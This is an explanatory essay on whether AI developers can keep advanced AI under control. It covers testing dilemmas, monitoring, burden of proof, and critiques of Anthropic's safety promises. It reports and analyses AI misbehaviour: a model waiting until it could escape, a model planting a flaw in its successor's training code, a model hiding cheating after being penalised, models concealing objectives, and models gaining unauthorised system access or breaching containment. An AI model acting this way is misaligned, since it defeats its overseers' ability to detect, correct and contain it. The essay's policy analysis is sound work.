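That confidence comes from experience with current models, which has been better than some critics acknowledge. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

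The two views are compatible because a more capable system has different options as well as more skill. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which a model could go rogue and succeed. Suppose a model behaves well in 10,000 trials in which it had no chance of escaping human control. At 95 per cent confidence, its failure rate in trials like those is below about 3 in 10,000, but its behaviour when it could escape has not been tested.

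Running those trials may be a bad idea. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Bengio, Russell and two co-authors described a dilemma in testing a very capable agent that plans far ahead. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape control is dangerous, but without that chance, an agent with bad intentions could behave well and wait, and the tester would learn little. They concluded that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this type.

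*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, similarly argues that because models increasingly recognise when people are watching or controlling them, future experiments will reveal "almost nothing new" about how they would behave without constraints. This may be too pessimistic, since researchers can also study a model's internal activity, which might reveal plans that its behaviour conceals. But nobody can yet read that activity well enough to rule such plans out.

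In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training selects for behaviour in the training environment, where many different internal drives can produce the same behaviour. They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced people who enjoy sex and sweet food. People later invented contraception and artificial sweeteners, which let them have the pleasure without the children or calories that used to come with it. A model could likewise behave as its developers wished until it had the power to satisfy its drives in some other way.

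The analogy with evolution is suggestive but loose, because developers can, to some extent, inspect their models, explain things to them and correct them partway through, and evolution could do none of this. Carlsmith suggests that developers could use this advantage by first getting a model to follow instructions reliably where failure is harmless, and making sure that it isn't faking. They would then study how its behaviour generalises to other kinds of situation until they could predict what it would do on dangerous inputs, and give it instructions that rule out going rogue. The plan doesn't require a trial run of a takeover, but it depends on developers being able to detect faking and on a science of generalisation that is still at an early stage.

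Developers can also argue that capability grows in steps. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, methods that worked on one will probably work on the next, and trusted models can help people oversee their successors. This argument depends on the steps being small. Hobbhahn (2026) reports in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Claude could make the code for training a small model run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. He also reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. If AI does more of the work of building AI, the steps may get larger, and people will have less time to learn from each model.

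### Detection is not prevention

Even if developers detect a model's misbehavior, as they also say they will, they may not stop it in time. Suppose a monitor flags an agent that is copying confidential files to an outside server. The alert prevents the theft only if it leads a person or an automated system to stop the copying before it finishes.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute explains that monitoring can prevent harm when a detection triggers an automated safeguard or a human review. In the strictest version, a monitor examines each action before it takes effect and holds back anything doubtful.

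Harmful actions are rare, so blocking of this kind can stop many more harmless actions than harmful ones. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless actions will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. The company could block every flagged action, which would make the agents fail at about 1,000 legitimate tasks, or have a person review every flag, more than 99 per cent of which would be false alarms. It will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, and the monitor will then miss more harmful actions.

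Some harmful actions also look harmless when they happen. For example, a model might deliberately leave a flaw in the training code for its successor. The flaw might do no damage for months, and once a monitor has approved the code, there may be no reason to check it again.

A developer that catches its model cheating still has to fix it, and retraining may teach the model to hide the cheating rather than stop. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down an intention to cheat, it learned to stop writing the intention down but often kept cheating.

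The argument that monitors can block bad actions also depends on the monitors continuing to work, and the evidence on that has been getting worse. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The institute adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, likewise warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading. The objection that detection is not prevention is weak when a monitor reliably blocks bad actions in time, but very strong when someone only reads the log the next morning.

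### Mistakes that leave no second attempt

Engineers have made many technologies safe by studying their failures. Air travel became very safe over decades as investigators examined each crash and manufacturers changed their designs. That method works only if people survive the failure and are still in charge afterward. Yampolskiy argues that people may get several attempts at controlling weaker systems but only one at the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself.

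Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling advanced AI to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but conditions in space always differ somewhat from those in the laboratory, and after launch they can't reach the probe to replace a part. The two argue that researchers likewise have to develop their methods on AI that can't overpower people, and that those methods have to work the first time they are used on AI that can.

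Small risks of irreversible failure add up over time. If each new generation of models carried a 1 per cent chance of a failure that nobody could undo, the chance of at least one such failure over 20 generations would be about 18 per cent. Amodei would object to the fixed 1 per cent because he thinks careful developers can lower the odds, which they can if they get useful warnings before such a failure.

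There are decent reasons to expect warnings before an AI system escapes control. Escaping would probably take several difficult steps, such as obtaining computers to run on and avoiding notice, and the system could fail at any of them. Less capable systems would presumably try first and fail visibly. The companies tightened their containment after the incidents of 2026, so they have already learned something from such warnings.

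Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable system to wait until it is likely to win. If so, warnings will come only from systems that are too weak or too clumsy to hide, and will stop at about the point where people need them most. The disagreement is about whether models will start trying to evade control before they are good at it. Incidents so far suggest that some models do overstep their limits clumsily. This is mildly reassuring, but no one can tell from them how many careful attempts there have been.

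### Who has to prove what

If people may not be able to correct a failure, they need the evidence beforehand. The two sides disagree about who should provide it. Bengio, Russell and colleagues argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, another 2024 article in *Science*, that developers should carry the burden of proof, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. In October 2025 both men signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

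Russell, who has sat on the panel of the AI Safety Index, a scorecard of AI companies, wants companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control is below one in 100 million, which he likens to the requirement for nuclear reactors. Trials alone could not show this, because 95 per cent confidence would require about 300 million years of failure-free operation, added up across all the systems on trial. Nuclear engineers reach such small numbers by measuring how often pumps and valves fail and calculating how often the failures would coincide. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often an AI model would resist being switched off, so for now Russell's standard would stop the development of any system to which it applied.

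Opponents of that standard think critics should have to show danger before anyone stops work. They argue that no important technology could have been proved safe in advance, and that delay also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment that AI might have found. Early failures to solve a problem are also weak evidence that it has no solution, a point Yampolskiy quotes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute.

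Much of this disagreement goes away if each party has to support only what it asserts. Yampolskiy asserts that full control is impossible, so he has to prove it. He gets close to a proof partly by setting the standard at 100 per cent safety, which no technology meets. He sets it there because he considers partial safety worthless when extinction is possible. A company that tells the public it can control its models needs to provide evidence that it can. Sceptics who say only that control "has not been shown" have the easiest task, because they need only point out that this evidence is missing.

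When nobody knows whether developers can control advanced AI, who should bear the burden of proof depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a mistake would do little harm and could be reversed, it makes sense to go ahead and learn. The worse and more permanent the mistake, the stronger the case for making developers show safety first. OpenAI's leaders accepted much of this reasoning in November, when they proposed that developers demonstrate their safeguards first. The harder question of what would count as a demonstration remains open.

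Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the field is not ready to say whether advanced AI can be controlled. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Companies also don't usually make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Her argument is awkward for both sides, because a burden of proof is of little use until people agree on what would count as proof. Until then, whether a developer has met that burden could depend entirely on how strict the regulator is.

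### The AI Security Institute's judgement

The sceptics' modest claim gained official support on 30 November 2026, when the British government published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the institute's two directors. Burnham read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee the same day. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute thinks AI could gain abilities faster than people gain the means to oversee and control it if nothing changes, though it is "highly uncertain" about this. The institute also judged that AI improving itself without human involvement had become a much closer prospect in recent months.

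The letter's second judgement, which has no such hedge in the passage The Straits Times quotes, is that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Unlike the first, which is a forecast and could easily turn out to be wrong, this judgement describes the present state of knowledge. It is almost exactly what Russell, Bengio and the others have been saying, and it carries particular weight because the institute tests frontier models before release and has no evident interest in disparaging the techniques it studies.

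The forecast's claims about capability rest partly on measurements. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then are improving faster still. Doubling every eight months means growth of about 2.8 times a year, and doubling every five months means about 5.3 times. These figures cover only one kind of skill. More importantly, the institute is comparing capability with oversight, which nobody can yet measure in the same way, and that alone would justify calling the forecast "highly uncertain".

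Burnham himself used firmer language in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, saying that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that people must always keep control over AI systems. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on four guardrails during Britain's presidency in 2027. The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Another is that independent experts should check that developers are managing the risks, so that governments don't have to rely on the developers' own account.

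## The case against taking the companies' word

Many of the industry's critics share Burnham's worry about relying on developers' accounts. A company selling AI has an obvious reason to claim that its models are under control. These critics think it also has reasons to claim that AI could destroy humanity, which would make both its warnings and its reassurances unreliable.

They agree on little else. Some think advanced AI may well kill everyone, and others think such talk distracts people from the harm AI is already doing.

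### What a company gains by warning

A company that calls its own product a threat to humanity may still be serving its own interests. For *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Garance Burke asked analysts, other experts and former government evaluators what the two companies stood to gain from such warnings. They thought the companies wanted public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the US midterm elections were weeks away.

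Warnings can also work as advertising, since a system powerful enough to threaten the world could presumably also handle routine business work. Ortutay (2026) observes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the combination of AI's enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The company courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety.

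Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of extinction distracts from current risks, such as military AI that helps to kill people. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says Anthropic's safety policy focused from the start on future catastrophes and neglected chatbots' everyday errors. She says the company marketed itself with a "veneer of safety".

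Anthropic told the AP that it had been calling for regulation for several years. This fairly answers the suspicion that it began warning about AI only as its share sale approached. CIO Dive reported in 2023 that Amodei and Altman had both signed a one-sentence statement that year calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But warning early doesn't rule out self-interest, because a reputation for caution was also useful to Anthropic in 2023.

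David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, also distrusts the warnings, but he wants the industry left alone, whereas Shoker wants more attention to present dangers. He blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks is a venture capitalist, so anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of Amodei's interests should also discount Sacks's reassurances.

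### The charge that the rules would favour their authors

Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) replies to a September 2026 essay in which Amodei called for slower AI development. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that AI companies in democracies commit to common rules, and that the US and China coordinate. Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, believes that Amodei means what he says but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public".

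Karpf argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the AI race when Amodei made them. Anthropic wants governments to require practices it already follows, so its rivals would bear most of the cost of changing. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf would prefer the government to write and enforce the rules. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

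Safety rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. Suppose an audit costs every developer $20 million a year. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 40 per cent of it on the audit. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a press report collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), and the audit would cost less than 0.1 per cent of that. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers. California's frontier AI law, for example, puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But an exemption doesn't help a challenger that has just outgrown it, and it doesn't strengthen rules that are too weak.

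It is hard to tell from Anthropic's proposals alone whether the charge is true, because a company that sincerely believed in outside evaluators and one looking for an advantage would both invite evaluators in and then ask for a law making rivals do the same. A better test is how Anthropic responds to rules that would burden it more than its competitors, or that would limit what it most wants to build. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, alleges that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. If true, that would be better evidence of its motives than the proposals are, although a company can also oppose a bill because it is badly written.

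A self-serving proposal may still be a good one. Bengio and Russell also want developers to prove their systems safe, and neither of them runs a company that sells frontier models. Karpf calls all three of Amodei's ideas potentially good. He objects mainly to leaving the industry in charge of them, and he expects evaluators without government backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain Enron.

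### AI as an ordinary technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind the warnings, no matter who gives them. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor mean "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, stresses that they never called AI unimportant.

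Narayanan and Kapoor consider "superintelligence" an incoherent idea because it conflates capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is what it can bring about in the world. An AI that knows how to empty a bank account still needs access to the account. In their view, controlling AI therefore largely means deciding what access to give it and checking how it uses that access, and engineers have long experience of both. Besides auditing and monitoring, *AI as Normal Technology* lists circuit breakers, which cut a system off when something abnormal happens, and least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

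They also answer takeover scenarios by arguing that organisations try a new system on minor jobs before trusting it with important decisions, and don't give it more responsibility if it misbehaves. This wouldn't stop the patient kind of system that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, unless people could detect it while its jobs were still minor.

The incidents of July 2026 fit the normal-technology view fairly well. Models broke into other organisations' computers partly because they had access they didn't need, and tightening permissions is an ordinary fix. OpenAI's strongest models later found holes in OpenAI's containment. This fits the view less well, because it suggests that permissions get harder to set correctly as the contained model gets better at engineering.

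Many readers came round to Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the two called this strange and asked how reliable anyone's evidence could be if one product changed their mind. Their prediction is mainly about how slowly businesses and institutions put new abilities to use, so a single model, whether impressive or disappointing, doesn't show whether they are right. Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products" in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay.

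Fast adoption would count against them, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, which is very fast growth for any technology, but it was still well under 1 per cent of American economic output.

Slow adoption of AI would not show that developers can control it. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of jumping from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI resembles earlier technologies. The public has more time to adapt if hospitals and banks adopt AI gradually, but that is little evidence that a developer can stop a model in its own laboratory. An argument that relies on organisations being slow to trust AI is also weakest for the companies that build it, because they adopt it fastest. Anthropic has told investors that its models write a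 large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research.

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice is more robust than their forecast. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and accidents, and they oppose nonproliferation, the effort to limit powerful AI to a few organizations. They think nonproliferation concentrates power and creates single points of failure. The organizations in control would probably be the companies now issuing the warnings, so people who fear superintelligence also have reason to take this objection seriously.

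### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using safety as a brand, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

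*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, contrasts the company's branding with what it calls a "reckless attempt" to build self-improving AI. The center had organised the 2023 extinction statement that Amodei signed. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that besides the lobbying, the center objects that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, and that in February the company dropped its commitment to pause even if rivals did not.

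The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Yampolskiy and Soares signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion, a record for a first share sale.

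Such a mixed group is harder to dismiss than a single faction because its members don't share one motive, but they may have signed for different reasons. An accelerationist can object to one company amassing power without objecting to the race. Some signatories also have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded a rival AI developer, xAI. Most of the others have no inside knowledge of Anthropic, and winning a mathematics prize doesn't help someone judge a company's containment, so the specific charges need checking regardless of who signed them.

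"Not a safe AI company" is also ambiguous. The signatories say that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and that they single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company. Their complaint therefore doesn't rule out that Anthropic is safer than its competitors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, goes further in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A company could fit that description because it is ahead in the race or because it is careless.

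Anthropic's spokesperson answered its critics in the safety movement, without mentioning the statement, by saying that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. This doesn't address the specific charges. A stronger defence comes from a critic, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September and said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon said his former colleagues knew the dangers well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly (Fortune, 2026). On this reasoning, if someone is going to build superintelligence regardless, it is better that a careful company does it.

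Every company can reason this way about its rivals, and the conclusion is also the one that makes its shareholders richest. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Such self-deception would be harder to detect than lying because the people making the argument would believe it.

### How much an interest should count

A speaker's interests can't make a statement false. They affect how much a listener learns from it, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows by how much:

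$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{false})}$$

Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a company can or can't control its next model, and the company then announces that it can. If the company would say so 95 per cent of the time when it was true and 80 per cent of the time when it was false, the announcement should raise the listener's confidence that the company can control the model only from 50 per cent to about 54.

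Suppose a company would admit a real weakness in its safeguards only 30 per cent of the time, and would admit to one that didn't exist 3 per cent of the time. If it admits a specific weakness, a listener who was 50 per cent confident that the weakness was real should become about 91 per cent confident. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same speaker can deserve very different amounts of trust on different subjects.

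A general warning that AI is dangerous comes closer to the first case. Companies can profit from such a warning, and it leaves open the possibility that their own models are fine. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made a much more damaging statement in September, which seems unlikely to have helped sell shares. The State of AI, an industry website, quotes him as writing that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

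A sacrifice is also evidence that someone holds a belief, but not that the belief is true. Coxon gave up a job over his fears, so they are very probably sincere, but he could still be mistaken. When Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about those two uses, but only weak evidence about whether it would hold back a profitable model it couldn't control.

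### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares, on 26 October 2026. Under US law, investors can sue over important falsehoods or omissions in it, and the directors who sign it and the banks that underwrite the sale can be liable too. The State of AI argued beforehand that talk of extinction had carried almost no consequences for Anthropic for five years and that the filing would change this.

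The law does little to discourage companies from overstating their risks, however. A company is much more likely to be sued for leaving out a risk than for listing one too many, so its lawyers tend to include everything. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to how worried the company is. The wording is a better guide, especially on subjects Anthropic's staff had already discussed in public.

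Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, both read the filing closely.

| Subject | In public | In the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent (Nolan) | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or give it a lot of autonomy |
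| Speed | Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet (Ortutay) | Capabilities may advance faster than Anthropic can develop safety measures |
| Slowing down | Amodei calls on the industry to slow down | Anthropic will host evaluators by itself, but will do the rest only if the whole industry does (Mowshowitz) |
| Self-improvement | Kaplan says developers must avoid it without human oversight | It is the core business plan, and without it Anthropic expects to lose to rivals (Mowshowitz) |

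The two accounts don't contradict each other outright, but Anthropic was calmer with investors. Mowshowitz thinks it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. Lawyers' habits could explain some of the difference. But Anthropic did tell shareholders that its product might threaten humanity, which it had little reason to do if its public warnings were pure marketing. The entry on self-improvement supports the center's charge that Anthropic sells investors the thing it warns about, although a plan to build self-improving AI under human oversight would be consistent with Kaplan's position.

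The most useful passages in Anthropic's prospectus are specific and unflattering. The company wrote that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The AI Security Institute and the sceptics have said similar things about current methods. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, but said it had found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. That reassurance deserves more weight in a prospectus than in a blog post, but a company can truthfully report finding no evidence even if its search was superficial.

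Liability is a weaker check on claims about catastrophe than on claims about revenue. Investors can sue over a fall in the share price, but the worst catastrophes might leave no investors or courts. Even for smaller disasters, the law requires companies to disclose what could hurt shareholders, so Anthropic's warnings tend to end with harm to "our business". Chakravorti (2026) therefore argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI companies should produce a second prospectus, covering the risks to everyone else.

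## Whether the companies have kept their safety commitments

A company's prospectus shows what it will admit when investors can sue it, but its record on earlier promises that became hard to keep is a better guide to whether it will keep the next one. Since 2023, the frontier developers have made enough dated, public promises for outsiders to check some of them. The developers have mostly kept the easier ones, such as publishing a document, but have weakened the most demanding one, the promise to pause, usually before it had constrained them.

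### How to test a promise

To test a promise, a reviewer first records its exact wording and date, because companies often revise their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's safety framework, went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The reviewer then writes down what an outsider would see if the company kept the promise, gathers the evidence, and judges the promise kept, broken, withdrawn or impossible to check.

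Anthropic's first policy, for example, required it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months, a promise that can be checked against the dates of the tests. Anthropic (2026) reports that a review of its first year under the policy found lapses, including a round of tests finished three days late. This broke the promise, but only trivially. Anthropic also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, which is more serious because a weak test can miss a dangerous ability. It judged that none of the lapses had made its models much less safe, and it lengthened the interval to six months. Outsiders know about the late tests only because Anthropic disclosed them, so a tester who penalizes every admitted lapse will mostly penalize companies for being honest.

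When a company withdraws a safety commitment, the timing also needs checking. Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher numbers for more dangerous models. In its 2023 announcement, reproduced in the post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, it committed to writing its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. On 31 March 2025 it dropped a closely related commitment, to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, saying this added unnecessary complexity. It switched on its ASL-3 safeguards that May. Anthropic didn't break the commitment, but it withdrew it within two months of when it would have had to meet it, and outsiders can learn nearly as much from such a withdrawal as from a breach.

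### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside each company attack its models before release, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

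Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit only for behaviour a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven scored zero.

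A zero on this scale could mean that a company guards its weights badly, or that it guards them well and says nothing. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't check the security promise for most of the sixteen companies. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but a company could let an auditor inspect its defences and publish only the conclusion. OpenAI's 83 per cent shows that it disclosed the most, but it may not have been the safest. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so it could have the same problem.

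At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and to do so by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

The promise to publish a safety framework is easy to test. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all had frameworks by the deadline. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft and then missed its own date for finishing it. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, broke its promise. It still had no published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

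The promise not to build is much harder to test, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models against them. A company that never announces that it has crossed a threshold may have been careful, or may have set or applied its thresholds too leniently.

Companies have also disagreed with their critics about when a safety report is due. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had labelled the early version experimental, replied that it was honouring them. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a safety document about six weeks later.

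None of these cases is a clear breach, because neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for reports, and the companies decide which models count as frontier models. But a report published three weeks after a model's release fails to serve its main purpose, because the public has already been using the model without knowing what the tests found. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set a firmer standard by promising summaries of its safety reports "when we deploy a model", so anyone can check whether they were published on time.

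### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in the 2023 announcement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. The version in force from May 2025 was more explicit. Anthropic wrote that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

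Under a footnote to the same policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency" in 2023, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it to ordinary competition.

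Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress into one:

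- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

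The two promises don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless or secretive, the situation Anthropic seems most likely to face. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies. In April it added that it remained free to pause at other times, and by July it had written into the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the two promises don't cover, though outsiders couldn't tell whether it had done so.

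Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The main one is a collective action problem, in which each company has reason to do what leaves everyone worse off. If one company stops while others carry on, Anthropic argues, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was inconclusive, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had also moved slowly, and a RAND report had described the strictest security standard as "currently not possible".

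These are serious reasons, and Anthropic could only have learned by trying that the thresholds were ambiguous. But the collective action problem already existed in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and it is an argument against any company ever promising to pause alone. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it stopped and others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen".

The timing also invites suspicion. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Under the old policy, once a model could do this, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Williams and Freund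 note that Anthropic no longer commits to making such a case, although its new Risk Reports, promised every three to six months, may contain some of the same analysis.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, also reacted badly at first but came to see the change more favourably. They think Anthropic's best option was to drop the promise openly, rather than keep it and fall behind or keep it and use the exception. They add that Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place. They still worry that a report admitting to an unacceptable risk will alarm people much less than a pause would have.

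"Withdrawn" is the right verdict because Anthropic announced and explained the change, and made it before the promise had forced a pause. The exception also meant that the promise had never been unconditional. But many people believed it was, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them, so those who trusted the company because of it have a fair complaint. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the commitment Anthropic signed in Seoul not to build dangerous models, which did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic could correctly answer that the Seoul commitment let each company choose its own thresholds, but that also shows how little it required.

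### The other companies' pause commitments

The Index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause, and that some companies had made those pledges depend on what competitors do.

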